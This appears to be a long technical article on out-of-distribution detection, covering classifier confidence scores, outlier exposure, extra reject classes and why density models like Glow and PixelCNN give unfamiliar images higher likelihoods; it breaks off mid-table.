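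Misclassified familiar images are also hard to separate from unfamiliar ones. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) examines classifiers trained on data with wrong labels. Of the familiar test images they misclassified, 93.2% had a maximum softmax probability (MSP) below the median, and the energy scores of these low-confidence errors overlapped those of unfamiliar images. Rejecting these images is a mistake only if the detector is meant to recognise new classes.

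The clearest case of the second mistake is the "Striped" class in Textures, a collection of surface patterns. ResNets and vision transformers trained on ImageNet were about as confident on striped images as on ImageNet images, and all the output-based scores were at about chance at telling the two apart. Stripes are probably strong evidence for a few ImageNet classes, such as the zebra, and weak evidence for the rest, so a label is easy to choose even when the picture shows only fabric.

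The problem extended beyond one odd class. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks on ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist, and found an average FPR95 of 66.5% for MSP and more than 60% for the maximum logit, energy and entropy (a measure of how evenly the softmax outputs are spread).

The figures were worse for language. BART, a language model, was trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and it was right 96.3% of the time on familiar test data. On SNLI, which has the same task but uses sentences based on image captions, FPR95 was between 95.0% and 95.7%. This is no better than chance, since random scores would also accept 95% of unfamiliar inputs. But because SNLI uses the same three labels, this is a covariate shift, and accepting its sentences may not be a mistake. QNLI is a better test because its task is different: deciding whether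 a sentence from Wikipedia contains the answer to a question. FPR95 on QNLI was 83% to 88% according to the paper's results table, but above 92% according to its text.

These experiments support a weaker conclusion than the one Li and colleagues draw. An average FPR95 of 66.5% is poor, but it is well below the 95% expected from random scores. Label uncertainty is therefore some evidence of unfamiliarity, at least for images. The argument does rule out any general guarantee that it will be good evidence for the next unfamiliar class, because that depends on which features the classifier needed.

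### Outlier exposure

If training on familiar inputs puts no constraint on the rest, an obvious remedy is to add some unfamiliar ones. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, train a classifier to give its usual answers on familiar inputs and equal probabilities to all classes on a large set of outliers. If p_k(x) is the softmax output for class k, the training loss is

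average of −log p_y(x) over familiar inputs x with label y
+ λ × average of −(log p₁(x′) + … + log p_K(x′)) / K over outliers x′

The second term is smallest when all K outputs are equal. With ten classes, it is 2.30 for equal outputs and 4.15 when one class gets 91% and each of the others gets 1%. For images, Hendrycks and colleagues set the weight λ to 0.5.

They trained standard classifiers for a few more rounds with outliers from large web collections, after removing images that overlapped with the familiar data. The test sets differed from the training outliers. The false alarm rates in the table are for a threshold that catches 95% of unfamiliar images, the reverse of the usual FPR95.

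| Training data | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, with outlier exposure | False alarms, MSP | False alarms, with outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% | 97.8% | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1% | 87.9% | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64.9% | 92.2% | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 66.5% | 90.6% | 63.5% | 28.2% |

Text classifiers improved too. For one that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, AUROC rose from 61.6% to 89.3%.

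The outliers used in training have to be varied and realistic. When they were familiar images with added noise, the network learned to recognise the noise and little else, and a CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved when its only outliers came from CIFAR-10's ten classes. Quantity mattered less, since 50,000 images from the web collection worked almost as well as far more. The outliers also do not have to resemble the inputs that the detector will receive. A house-number classifier trained with natural photographs as outliers became better at detecting emojis.

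Li and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 network normally and another with outlier exposure. The second was better at detecting most of the unfamiliar sets, though not MNIST digits, which differ greatly from the photographs used as outliers. But its accuracy was lower on ordinary test images, and more than 10% lower on covariate-shifted images, which showed known classes but came from other collections or had been corrupted by effects such as blur and fog. Training a network to give low confidence on a wide range of unusual pictures may also lower its confidence on unusual pictures of the classes it was trained to recognize.

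Hendrycks and colleagues chose the weight λ so that it barely affected ordinary accuracy. Li and colleagues used the same weight, 0.5, but trained with outliers from the start for 100 rounds instead of adding them briefly at the end. Part of the loss in accuracy may therefore come from how long and how heavily the training uses outliers. A developer who expects changes in lighting or camera should measure accuracy under those changes before adopting the method.

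### Adding a class for everything else

A more direct remedy is to add a "none of these" output, as Shah did with the apple-leaf classifier. The network can then reject an input instead of having to assign it to one of the known classes, but it still needs training examples of inputs that belong to none of them.

Li and colleagues tested whether a network trained with examples of an extra "none of these" class could recognise other unfamiliar objects. They trained it on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, and used cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly assigned bottles and cans to the extra class because they resemble cups. It failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups or skyscrapers.

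Fooling images are a harder test, because someone can search for new ones after each round of training. Nguyen and colleagues retrained their digit classifier with an extra class for the images that had fooled it. A new search still found images that the retrained network misclassified with 99.99% confidence, even after 15 repetitions, when fooling images made up a quarter of the training set. On ImageNet, one round of retraining cut the median confidence in new fooling images from 88.1% to 11.7%. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this is because artificial patterns are easier to tell from photographs than from digits. The retrained ImageNet network also put 45 of 70 recognisable computer-generated pictures in the fooling class, so it had learned to detect the style of picture rather than the absence of a known object.

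Hendrycks and colleagues report that adding an extra class was less effective than outlier exposure, while Rashid and colleagues found it more effective on four of five training sets. Neither method removes the geometric problem in an ordinary ReLU network, since the extra logit is also linear in α and need not have the steepest slope.

Rashid and colleagues change the extra logit so that it has to win far from the data. If G(x) is the network's vector of internal features, an ordinary logit is a weighted sum of those features. The extra one is a weighted sum of their squares, with only positive weights:

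z_{K+1}(x) = w · G(x)² + b

Doubling the features doubles the feature-dependent part of an ordinary logit but quadruples that of the extra logit. Rashid and colleagues prove that, as α grows, no known class's probability can then approach 100%, and that in ReLU networks the extra class becomes the most probable along almost every ray. The table gives FPR95 for CIFAR-10 networks on noise multiplied by 10,000 and on six ordinary test sets, which include photographs and valid noise images.

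| Method | Scaled noise | Ordinary test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training with MSP | 100% | 51.1% |
| Outlier exposure | 100% | 11.7% |
| Plain extra class | 20% | 5.7% |
| Extra class with squared features | 0% | 6.0% |
| Gaussian density model of the features | 0% | 38.0% |

The 20% for the plain extra class is an average over five runs, with a margin of error of 20 percentage points, which would result if one run failed completely and the other four succeeded. Fine-tuning with the energy score was no safer on scaled noise, where its FPR95 was 100% for four of the five training sets.

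The comparison is good evidence that the two causes are separate. Outlier exposure greatly improves detection on ordinary sets but does not help detect scaled noise. The Gaussian density model catches all the scaled noise but performs much worse on ordinary sets than any method trained with outliers. Squaring the features fixes the network's behaviour on arbitrarily large inputs but barely changes detection on ordinary sets. For a system that only receives valid images, that behaviour matters less than what the network learned about unfamiliar content.

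### Do pretraining and scale solve the problem?

Defenders of classifier-based detection reply that these failures shrink as networks improve. A network that has to distinguish only cars from trucks can ignore whatever makes a dog a dog, but one pretrained on a huge variety of images needs many more features, and some of them will also separate unfamiliar classes from familiar ones. Li and colleagues accept that larger networks and more pretraining reliably improve benchmark results. Their own FPR95 figures, with ImageNet as the familiar data, include these:

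| Network | ImageNet-OOD, MSP | ImageNet-OOD, maximum logit | Textures, MSP | Textures, maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.2% | 84.6% | 71.0% | 57.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | 80.4% | 66.2% | 54.4% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 69.6% | 71.0% | 55.1% | 46.8% |
| ViT-L/14, CLIP pretraining | 68.6% | 68.5% | 54.3% | 44.1% |
| ViT-G/14, DINOv2 pretraining | 56.2% | 44.8% | 48.0% | 34.4% |

The last network is a very large vision transformer trained on unlabeled internet images. With the maximum logit as the score, its FPR95 on ImageNet-OOD is roughly half of ResNet-18's, but it still accepts 44.8% of the unfamiliar images.

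To find out what limits the larger networks, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on a network's internal features to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones. A real detector could not be trained this way, because it would need examples of the unfamiliar images in advance. Even with this advantage, the classifier's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD stayed more than five percentage points short of 100% with the largest network's features. Li and colleagues treat this shortfall as irreducible for any detector using those features, and find that it shrinks very slowly with scale. "Irreducible" is too strong, since a linear classifier can miss differences that a curved boundary would pick up, but the result is still a useful estimate of what the features contain.

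Real detectors did worse than this linear classifier at every scale, and much of the gap came from features irrelevant to the task. The Mahalanobis distance, a common feature-based score, measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest class average, relative to the features' normal spread. Restricting it to the most useful directions in feature space raised its AUROC by more than ten points on average for four ResNets and vision transformers. But choosing those directions requires unfamiliar examples, and the choice does not transfer to other unfamiliar datasets. The 32 directions that helped one vision transformer detect ImageNet-OOD made it worse at detecting Textures and iNaturalist.

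Li and colleagues also compared 54 networks with different designs and pretraining. MSP's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose roughly in line with ImageNet accuracy until accuracy reached about 75%, after which the pretraining data mattered more. Some of the best networks were pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD takes its images. Their AUROC was much higher than that of other networks with nearly the same accuracy. These networks had already been trained on the supposedly unfamiliar classes, so pretraining may help partly by making the test inputs more familiar. The same may be true of pretraining on internet images, which probably include pictures of most of the classes in any public benchmark.

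## Why do density models rate some foreign images above their own training data?

Unlike a classifier, a density model learns the distribution of its inputs, so it seems better suited to detecting unfamiliar ones. In 1994 Bishop proposed rejecting any input x with a low likelihood p(x).

Training raises the density at the training images. Because the density must integrate to one over all possible images, this tends to lower it elsewhere, including at strange inputs. But strange inputs can still have a very high density if they occupy a small enough region. The probability that a sample falls in a small region is roughly the density there multiplied by the region's volume, so the model can give a tiny region a very high density and still almost never produce a sample from it.

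### How density models compute a likelihood

An autoregressive model such as PixelCNN generates an image one pixel value at a time, predicting each value from the earlier ones. The likelihood is the product of these predictions:

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_d | x₁, …, x_{d−1})

A normalizing flow is an invertible function f that turns an image x into noise z = f(x) with a simple density p_z, usually a standard Gaussian. The likelihood then follows from the change-of-variables formula:

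log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The determinant measures how much f stretches volume near x. For example, if an image has a single pixel and f(x) = 2x, the noise is spread over twice the width of the data, so the density of x is twice that of z.

Both kinds of model give an exact likelihood. A variational autoencoder (VAE) gives only a lower bound. It generates images from random codes z, and the exact likelihood would require an average over every possible code. Instead, a second network q(z | x) guesses which codes could have produced the image:

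log p(x) ≥ average of log p(x | z) over the guessed codes − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term measures how well the guessed codes reproduce the image. The second, a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the distribution of guessed codes departs from the distribution the model normally draws codes from.

Papers usually report likelihoods in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) / d for an image with d pixel values. Lower numbers mean higher likelihood. *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh, 2021) connects this measure to file size, because a lossless compressor built on the model needs about −log₂ p(x) bits to store x. Images with higher likelihood therefore compress to smaller files.

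### House numbers score higher than the training photographs

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a widely used flow, on CIFAR-10 photographs and tested it on SVHN house numbers. They trained a second Glow model on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grey pictures of clothing, and tested it on MNIST digits. The table gives bits per dimension.

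| Images tested | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 3.386 | 2.902 |
| Test images from the same collection | 3.464 | 2.958 |
| Unfamiliar images (SVHN or MNIST) | 2.389 | 1.833 |
| One uniform colour (mid-grey or black) | 0.589 | 0.339 |
| Random noise | 15.773 | 8.686 |

Both models gave the unfamiliar images a higher likelihood than their own training images. Over the 3,072 pixel values of a 32 × 32 colour image, the average house number takes about 7,300 bits to encode and the average CIFAR-10 test photograph about 10,600. This 3,300-bit gap makes the density at a typical house number roughly 10⁹⁹⁴ times higher than at a typical photograph. The whole distribution of SVHN scores was shifted, so a few outliers did not cause the gap.

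PixelCNN and a VAE behaved the same way on both pairs. Glow trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, also gave higher likelihoods to SVHN than to the faces. When trained on ImageNet, it gave higher likelihoods to SVHN, and slightly higher ones to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, than to ImageNet. The problem occurred throughout training, so stopping early would not have avoided it. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models left the gap almost unchanged.

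The effect disappears when the training and foreign datasets are swapped. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) reports AUROCs for Glow in both directions. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) does the same for a diffusion model, a newer kind of generative model that turns noise into images in many small steps.

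| Training data | Unfamiliar data | Glow | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 5.5% | 6.4% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 99.1% | 99.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 13.3% | 24.0% |
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 99.96% | 99.6% |

An AUROC of 5.5% means that a random house-number image had a higher likelihood than a random photograph about 94.5% of the time. A developer who tested only a model trained on SVHN would conclude that likelihood is an almost perfect detector.

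The models do not generate the foreign images they rate so highly. For example, samples from the CIFAR-10 model never look like house numbers. An explanation therefore has to show why the likelihoods are high, why this happens in only one direction, and why the models do not generate such images.

### Low variance

A simple Gaussian model already shows the first two effects. Suppose the model has learned that each pixel value follows N(0, 1), a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and this is exactly right for the familiar data. The log-density of one value is

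log p(x) = −½ log(2π) − x²/2

The average of x² is 1 for familiar data, so the second term lowers the log-likelihood by 0.5 nats on average. (A nat is the unit of a natural logarithm, about 1.44 bits.) If the unfamiliar data are also normally distributed, with the same mean but a variance of 0.01, the term lowers it by only 0.005 nats on average. The unfamiliar data therefore score 0.495 nats higher per dimension, or about 1,520 nats higher over 3,072 dimensions, even though the model matches the familiar data's distribution exactly.

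In the opposite direction, the model is N(0, 0.01) and the penalty is x²/0.02, which averages 0.5 nats on the model's own data and 50 nats on data from N(0, 1). The wide data therefore score 49.5 nats lower per dimension, and the detector works very well.

Nalisnick and colleagues argue that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10 in much the same way, with roughly the same mean and a smaller variance. They approximate the log-likelihood by a quadratic around the shared mean. The average advantage of unfamiliar data q over familiar data p* is then

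½ Tr(H (Σ_q − Σ_p*))

where Σ_q and Σ_p* are the covariance matrices of the two datasets and H contains the second derivatives of log p at the mean. If log p curves downwards, as it does for a Gaussian, lower variance gives a higher likelihood.

They calculated H for a version of Glow in which f stretches volume equally for every image. Summed over all pixels, SVHN's variance is 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 in the three colour channels, against 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. The predicted advantage for SVHN is

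(12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²) / (2σ²)

where the α's depend on the network's weights and σ² is the variance of the noise. Every term is a square multiplied by a positive number, so the formula predicts the paradox whatever the weights are.

Variation in the stretching term cannot be the whole reason Glow gives SVHN house numbers a higher likelihood than photographs, because they still scored higher in this version, where stretching is the same for every image. The term had seemed responsible because in ordinary Glow, house numbers scored much higher than photographs on it, but slightly lower on the noise term, as they should.

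Two other observations support the variance account. Moving pixel values towards mid-grey, which lowers their variance, raised the likelihood of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images. The ImageNet model also gave higher likelihoods to datasets with lower variance, with SVHN lowest in variance and highest in likelihood. But the formula covers only constant-volume flows, and Nalisnick and colleagues call its quadratic approximation crude. The approximation is accurate only near the mean image, and real photographs can be far from that mean. The account also does not explain why the CIFAR-10 model never generates a house number.

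### Typical sets

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, take up that last question. The density of a standard Gaussian in d dimensions is highest at the centre, but samples are almost never near it. The log-density at x is

log p(x) = −(d/2) log(2π) − ‖x‖²/2

Each squared coordinate averages 1, so ‖x‖² is close to d for nearly every sample. With d = 3,072, samples lie about √3,072 ≈ 55.4 from the centre, and the log-density at the centre is 3,072/2 = 1,536 nats higher than at a typical sample. The standard deviation of the samples' log-densities is only about 39 nats.

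Samples rarely fall near the centre because the region there has so little volume. A ball with half the radius has 2⁻³⁰⁷² of the volume. The density inside it exceeds that of a typical sample by at most 1,536 nats, a factor of about 2²²¹⁶, so the smaller ball holds at most 2⁻⁸⁵⁶ of the probability.

The typical set is the region where nearly all samples fall. It contains the inputs for which −log p(x) is within a small margin ε of its average, which is the distribution's entropy. For a Gaussian centred on a uniformly grey picture, the grey picture has the highest density, but the samples look like static. Similarly, the Fashion-MNIST model gave its highest likelihood to an all-black picture, which never appeared in its observed samples.

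In the Gaussian example, typicality and low variance explain the same effect. Data from N(0, 0.01) lie about 5.5 from the centre, much closer than the shell that contains the model's samples. Being so close to the centre gives these points high density and also explains why they don't appear among the samples.

It is less clear that trained image models work this way. Choi and colleagues, who independently reported the CIFAR-10 and SVHN result, considered typicality and decided it was not crucial. An unfamiliar input can also have an ordinary likelihood. Kirichenko and colleagues found an AUROC of 52.9% for Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CelebA faces. If the two sets of scores overlap as closely as that figure suggests, a test for unusually high or low likelihoods will probably miss most of the faces.

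### Simple images and entropy

SVHN and MNIST images are also simpler than the photographs and clothing they outscore, and simple images take fewer bits to store. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, express the effect of simplicity with a standard identity. If data come from a distribution Q, their average log-likelihood under a model P is

average of log p(x) = −KL(Q ‖ P) − H(Q)

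The KL divergence is zero if the model matches Q and grows as the two differ more. The entropy H(Q) measures how unpredictable the data are. Increasing either one lowers the score, and a detector measures only their sum.

In the Gaussian example, the mismatch between the unfamiliar data and the model lowers the data's average log-likelihood by 1.81 nats per dimension. Their entropy is 2.30 nats per dimension lower than that of the familiar data, which raises the average log-likelihood by the same amount. The net increase is 0.495 nats per dimension, as before.

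A higher average doesn't by itself mean that most unfamiliar images score higher. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to show when it does. If μ is the average gap in log-likelihood and σ² the sum of the variances of the two sets of scores, an unfamiliar image outscores a familiar one with probability at least

1 − σ²/μ²

In the Gaussian example, μ is about 1,520 and σ² is about 1,536, so the probability of failure is at least 99.9%. Failure is nearly certain in high dimensions because the mean gap μ grows in proportion to d, while the standard deviation σ grows only in proportion to √d.

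The identity is exact, but the paper does not measure the two terms for real images because entropy is very hard to estimate in high dimensions. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem also point out a problem with their explanation. If no CIFAR-10 image could also be an SVHN image, a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would give every house number zero density. The KL divergence would then be infinite, and no difference in entropy could compensate. They concede that poor fit may be part of the problem, since real models give house numbers high densities.

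### Local pixel correlations

Kirichenko and colleagues looked for the cause inside the flows. Glow and RealNVP, an earlier flow, consist mainly of coupling layers. Each layer leaves one part of the image unchanged and uses it to transform the rest:

y_hidden = (x_hidden + t) × exp(s)

A network computes the shift t and the scale s from the unchanged part. The stretching term adds the sum of the s values to the log-likelihood, so larger scales raise it. But a large scale also magnifies x_hidden + t, and large outputs have low density under the Gaussian. A large s therefore increases the likelihood overall only where −t accurately predicts the hidden pixels.

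An image's likelihood depends on how well the network can predict some of its pixels from the others, and the effect can be large. In a flow with one such layer, if the prediction for a pixel is off by e, the part of its log-likelihood that depends on s is s − ½e² exp(2s). This is largest when s = −log e, where it equals −log e − ½. Reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore adds 2.3 nats for that pixel.

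Hidden pixels are easy to predict when they alternate with visible ones in a checkerboard pattern, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, whether the image shows clothing, digits, faces or house numbers. Kirichenko and colleagues plotted the outputs of each layer and found that flows trained on clothing predicted the pixels of digits well. The scales were largest in backgrounds and patches of a single colour, which make up much of a simple image.

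They then hid whole halves of the image, so that the layers could no longer predict pixels from their neighbours. The first layer of a three-layer flow predicted the bottom half poorly, but the next two layers made almost perfect predictions, even for digits. The first layer had encoded information about the top half into the bottom half, where the second layer could use it. Without that information, a network trained only on clothing could not work out the top of a "7" from its bottom.

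The strongest evidence comes from experiments in which Kirichenko and colleagues blocked these shortcuts. They forced the prediction network's internal signal through a narrow layer with only 10 or 50 values, too few to copy the image. A flow trained on Fashion-MNIST then gave clothing much higher likelihoods than digits. The same change helped a flow trained on CelebA, which still gave SVHN images slightly higher likelihoods than faces.

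Training the flow model RealNVP on features from an ImageNet classifier instead of on pixels also improved detection, raising the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 6.0% to 73.3%. The features have 1,792 dimensions, so high dimension alone does not produce the paradox. Part of the improvement may come from the classifier's training on labelled photographs.

Kirichenko and colleagues also prove that the training objective cannot prevent the problem. For any bounded density and any finite set of unfamiliar images, another density exists with exactly the same values on the training images and arbitrarily high values on the unfamiliar ones. This second density matches the original in tiny balls around the training images and puts the remaining probability into even smaller balls around the unfamiliar ones. Both densities have the same training likelihood, so the model's design and training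 procedure determine which kind of density it learns.

Flows can separate the datasets if trained to do so. Kirichenko and colleagues successfully trained one to give CIFAR-10 high likelihoods and CelebA low ones. But SVHN, which was not used in training, still scored about as high as CIFAR-10.

To measure how much of the likelihood comes from local structure, Zhang and colleagues compared a full PixelCNN with a local version that predicts each pixel only from earlier pixels at most three rows or columns away. The local model's samples have plausible textures but show nothing recognisable. The table gives bits per dimension for models trained on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST. KMNIST consists of handwritten Japanese characters.

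| Training data | Test data | Full model | Local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.12 | 3.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 3.33 | 3.35 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 2.78 | 2.89 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 1.50 | 1.49 |
| Fashion-MNIST | KMNIST | 2.48 | 2.44 |

Modelling an image's wider structure as well as its local texture saves 0.13 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, the training data, and nothing on SVHN. A detector needs this kind of evidence because it is specific to the training data. But the total likelihood hides it, because SVHN images need 0.99 fewer bits per dimension than CIFAR-10 images overall, more than seven times the saving. A model that has learned only local texture shows almost the same gap.

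Coupling layers are found only in flows, so they cannot explain why the paradox also occurs in PixelCNNs, VAEs and diffusion models. The comparison by Zhang and colleagues suggests that easily predicted pixels dominate the likelihood in at least PixelCNN as well as in flows.

### High density in thin regions

Kamkari and colleagues explain how a model can give images of house numbers a high density and still never generate one, without assuming that these images lie near the centre of a Gaussian. Natural images occupy only a thin part of the space of possible images, because most combinations of pixel values look like static. A given image can therefore change in only a limited number of independent directions and remain realistic. This number is the image's local intrinsic dimension, and it is lower for simple images than for complex ones.

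One example is a model of three-dimensional data with two Gaussian clusters. Each cluster has a large width σ in some directions and a tiny width ε in the rest.

| | Share of samples | Widths | Density at the centre, up to a common factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar cluster | 1 − δ | σ, σ, ε | (1 − δ) / (σ²ε) |
| Unfamiliar cluster | δ | ε, σ, ε | δ / (σε²) |

The familiar cluster is a thin two-dimensional sheet, and the unfamiliar cluster is a thin one-dimensional thread. The thread is denser than the sheet whenever ε is less than about σδ. With σ = 1, δ = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 10⁻⁹, the thread produces only one sample in a million but is a thousand times denser than the sheet, because it occupies a billionth of the sheet's volume.

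If a model places a millionth of its probability on foreign images, the average log-likelihood of the familiar data falls by only about a millionth of a nat, so training does little to remove that probability.

This also explains why the effect is one-sided. If the unfamiliar data had more dimensions than the familiar data, they would occupy a larger volume. A high density there would then give them a large share of the probability, and the model would generate such images.

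To test the account, Kamkari and colleagues estimated local dimension from the trained models. Under a flow trained on Fashion-MNIST, MNIST digits had higher likelihoods than clothing but lower estimated dimensions, as the account predicts. The two sets overlapped on each measure alone, but likelihood and dimension together separated them clearly. This separation is good evidence that the dense regions around simple images are thin.

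The evidence for the actual dimension values is weaker. The estimates for diffusion models differ greatly from those of established methods, and Kamkari and colleagues suggest that their approach works because it needs only the ranking of the estimates. Their account also doesn't explain why the model places a thin region of high density around house numbers in particular. To explain this, they rely on the finding that flows assign higher likelihoods to images with local pixel correlations, and they suppose that other models behave similarly.

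### A change of coordinates can reorder densities

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, question whether low density should count as a sign of strangeness at all. An image can be stored in many ways that preserve all its information, and converting between them is an invertible change of coordinates. Whether the image is anomalous should not depend on that choice. Its density does. If f converts x to new coordinates,

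density of f(x) = p(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|

Stretching the space around a point lowers the density there, and squeezing it raises the density. If input A has density 2 and input B has density 0.5, a conversion that stretches the space around A tenfold and leaves the space around B unchanged lowers A's density to 0.2. B now looks more normal than A, although neither the inputs nor their probabilities have changed.

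Le Lan and Dinh prove that converting inputs to another representation can change their densities almost without limit. Nearly any continuous distribution can be converted into a uniform one, in which every input has the same density. Other conversions can give the inputs any densities that vary continuously and stay above some fixed positive minimum. In two or more dimensions, a conversion can even swap the densities of any two chosen inputs while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Typicality tests fail as well, because they also depend on density.

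They illustrate the problem with pixel colours. Almost all the pixels are near-black, spread evenly over a cube of colour values with sides of length 10. About one in a thousand is white, within a cube with sides of length 1. (The paper prints this share as 1001⁻³, but its densities require 1/1001.) One in ten thousand is a particular dark grey, within a cube of the same size as the white one. The near-black pixels are a thousand times as common as the white ones but occupy a thousand times the volume, so both have a density of about 0.001. The grey has a density of 0.0001. A perfect density model therefore flags the grey pixels, which are hardly visible against the black, and accepts the conspicuous white ones.

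Le Lan and Dinh concede that people rarely choose coordinates to defeat a detector. But camera settings, tone processing and downsampling transform images for reasons unrelated to anomaly detection. Pixel values are one possible choice of coordinates, and anyone who relies on pixel-space densities should be able to explain why that choice suits the task. Comparing two densities avoids the problem because the stretching factor cancels in their ratio, but it requires choosing a second density. Le Lan and Dinh cite a concurrent proof that no test can beat chance against an unspecified outlier distribution.

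### Where the explanations compete and where they fit together

The main disagreement is over whether a perfect model would show the paradox. The variance, typicality and entropy accounts allow it, as does the coordinate argument. Kamkari and colleagues think a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would give house numbers a density of about zero, because they find it extremely plausible that no image belongs to both datasets. They think the learned density is wrong around the house numbers, but in such a small volume that the model can still be good in other respects.

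Le Lan and Dinh reply that even the slightest Gaussian noise in the data makes the density positive everywhere. That is true, but the density can still be extremely small. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 and a house number differs from every possible photograph by 0.1 in each pixel value, the noise model lowers its log-density by 50 nats per dimension. SVHN's measured advantage over CIFAR-10 is about 0.75 nats per dimension. Slight noise therefore can't explain why house numbers score higher in pixel coordinates, and an error in the learned density seems the more likely cause for that pair of datasets. This doesn't affect Le Lan and Dinh's theorem, which concerns what densities can establish in general.

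The ranking also depends on the model, not only on the data. Kamkari and colleagues took a flow and a diffusion model trained on Fashion-MNIST and tested them on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. The AUROC was 8.5% for the flow and 95.2% for the diffusion model. Both tests used the same two datasets, so properties of the data such as variance, entropy and dimension cannot alone explain the difference. Narrowing the prediction network in a flow also changed the ranking without changing the data.

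The accounts otherwise describe different parts of one process. Local correlations explain why a network trained on photographs gives high densities to smooth, simple images it has never seen. The thin-region account explains why the network doesn't generate such images and why training doesn't lower their densities. Entropy and variance help predict which datasets will get these high densities.

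The usual test pairs can't show which property of simple images matters most, because a plain digit on a plain background has low entropy, low dimension, easily predicted pixels and often low variance. A correction based on any one of these properties can therefore work well on these pairs even if that property is not the cause of the high likelihoods. An image with a black left half and a white right half would be more informative. Its pixels are far from mid-grey, so the variance account predicts a low likelihood, but nearly all of them are easy to predict from their neighbours.

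## Can corrected likelihood scores detect unfamiliar inputs?

A density model trained on familiar data estimates p(x | familiar), but a detector has to judge whether x is more likely to have come from somewhere else. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x is unfamiliar are proportional to

p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar)

Li and colleagues point out that the denominator alone generally gives no information about this ratio. Corrected likelihood scores therefore rely on an additional assumption, either about the numerator or about how familiar inputs behave under the model.

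*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) compares several corrections on ResFlow, a normalizing flow without coupling layers. The table gives AUROCs for three of them, which compare an image's likelihood with its likelihood under a second model (ratio), with the size of the compressed image, or with the average likelihood of the training data (typicality).

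| Familiar | Unfamiliar | Plain likelihood | Ratio | Compressed size | Typicality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.6% | 85.1% | 79.4% | 88.7% |
| CelebA | SVHN | 1.6% | 44.6% | 80.0% | 94.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 63.5% | 70.2% | 62.5% | 36.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 88.0% | 97.2% | 88.1% | 77.0% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 96.4% | 99.1% | 99.4% |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 18.3% | 57.4% | 60.8% |
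| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 97.9% | 8.7% | 34.1% | 96.9% |

Each correction greatly improves the CIFAR-10 model's detection of SVHN but does worse than chance on at least one other pair of datasets. Kim and Yoon ran all the methods themselves on one kind of normalizing flow, so a method might do better with the model its inventors used.

### Likelihood ratios

Ren and colleagues (2019) subtract the log-likelihood under a background model B from that under the main model M:

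log p_M(x) − log p_B(x)

The background model is trained on the same data as the main model, but with random changes added. These changes should destroy what is distinctive about the training data but leave its general surface features. If both models handle those features equally well, their contribution cancels from the corrected score.

Zhang and colleagues trained a full PixelCNN and a local one on CIFAR-10, without using noisy images to train the local model. Their results show how a likelihood ratio can correct plain likelihood, which favours house numbers over photographs. The full model gave higher likelihoods than the local one to photographs but not to house numbers, so the ratio favours photographs.

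The assumption behind the likelihood ratio fails if the background model misses general features of the data or learns distinctive ones. In Kim and Yoon's comparison, the ratio raised AUROC from 88.0% to 97.2% for detecting digits with a model trained on clothing images, but lowered it from 97.9% to 8.7% for detecting clothing with a model trained on digits. Without examples of unfamiliar inputs, a developer has no direct way to tell in advance whether the ratio will help or hurt detection.

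### Subtracting the compressed size

Serrà and colleagues (2019) correct for simplicity. They compress the image with an ordinary lossless program such as PNG and subtract its compressed size L(x), in bits, from the number of bits that the density model needs:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

A higher S means a more suspicious image. In the examples below, the model bits for the photograph and the house number are the averages for Glow trained on CIFAR-10. The other numbers are invented.

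| Training data | Image | Model bits | Compressed size | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
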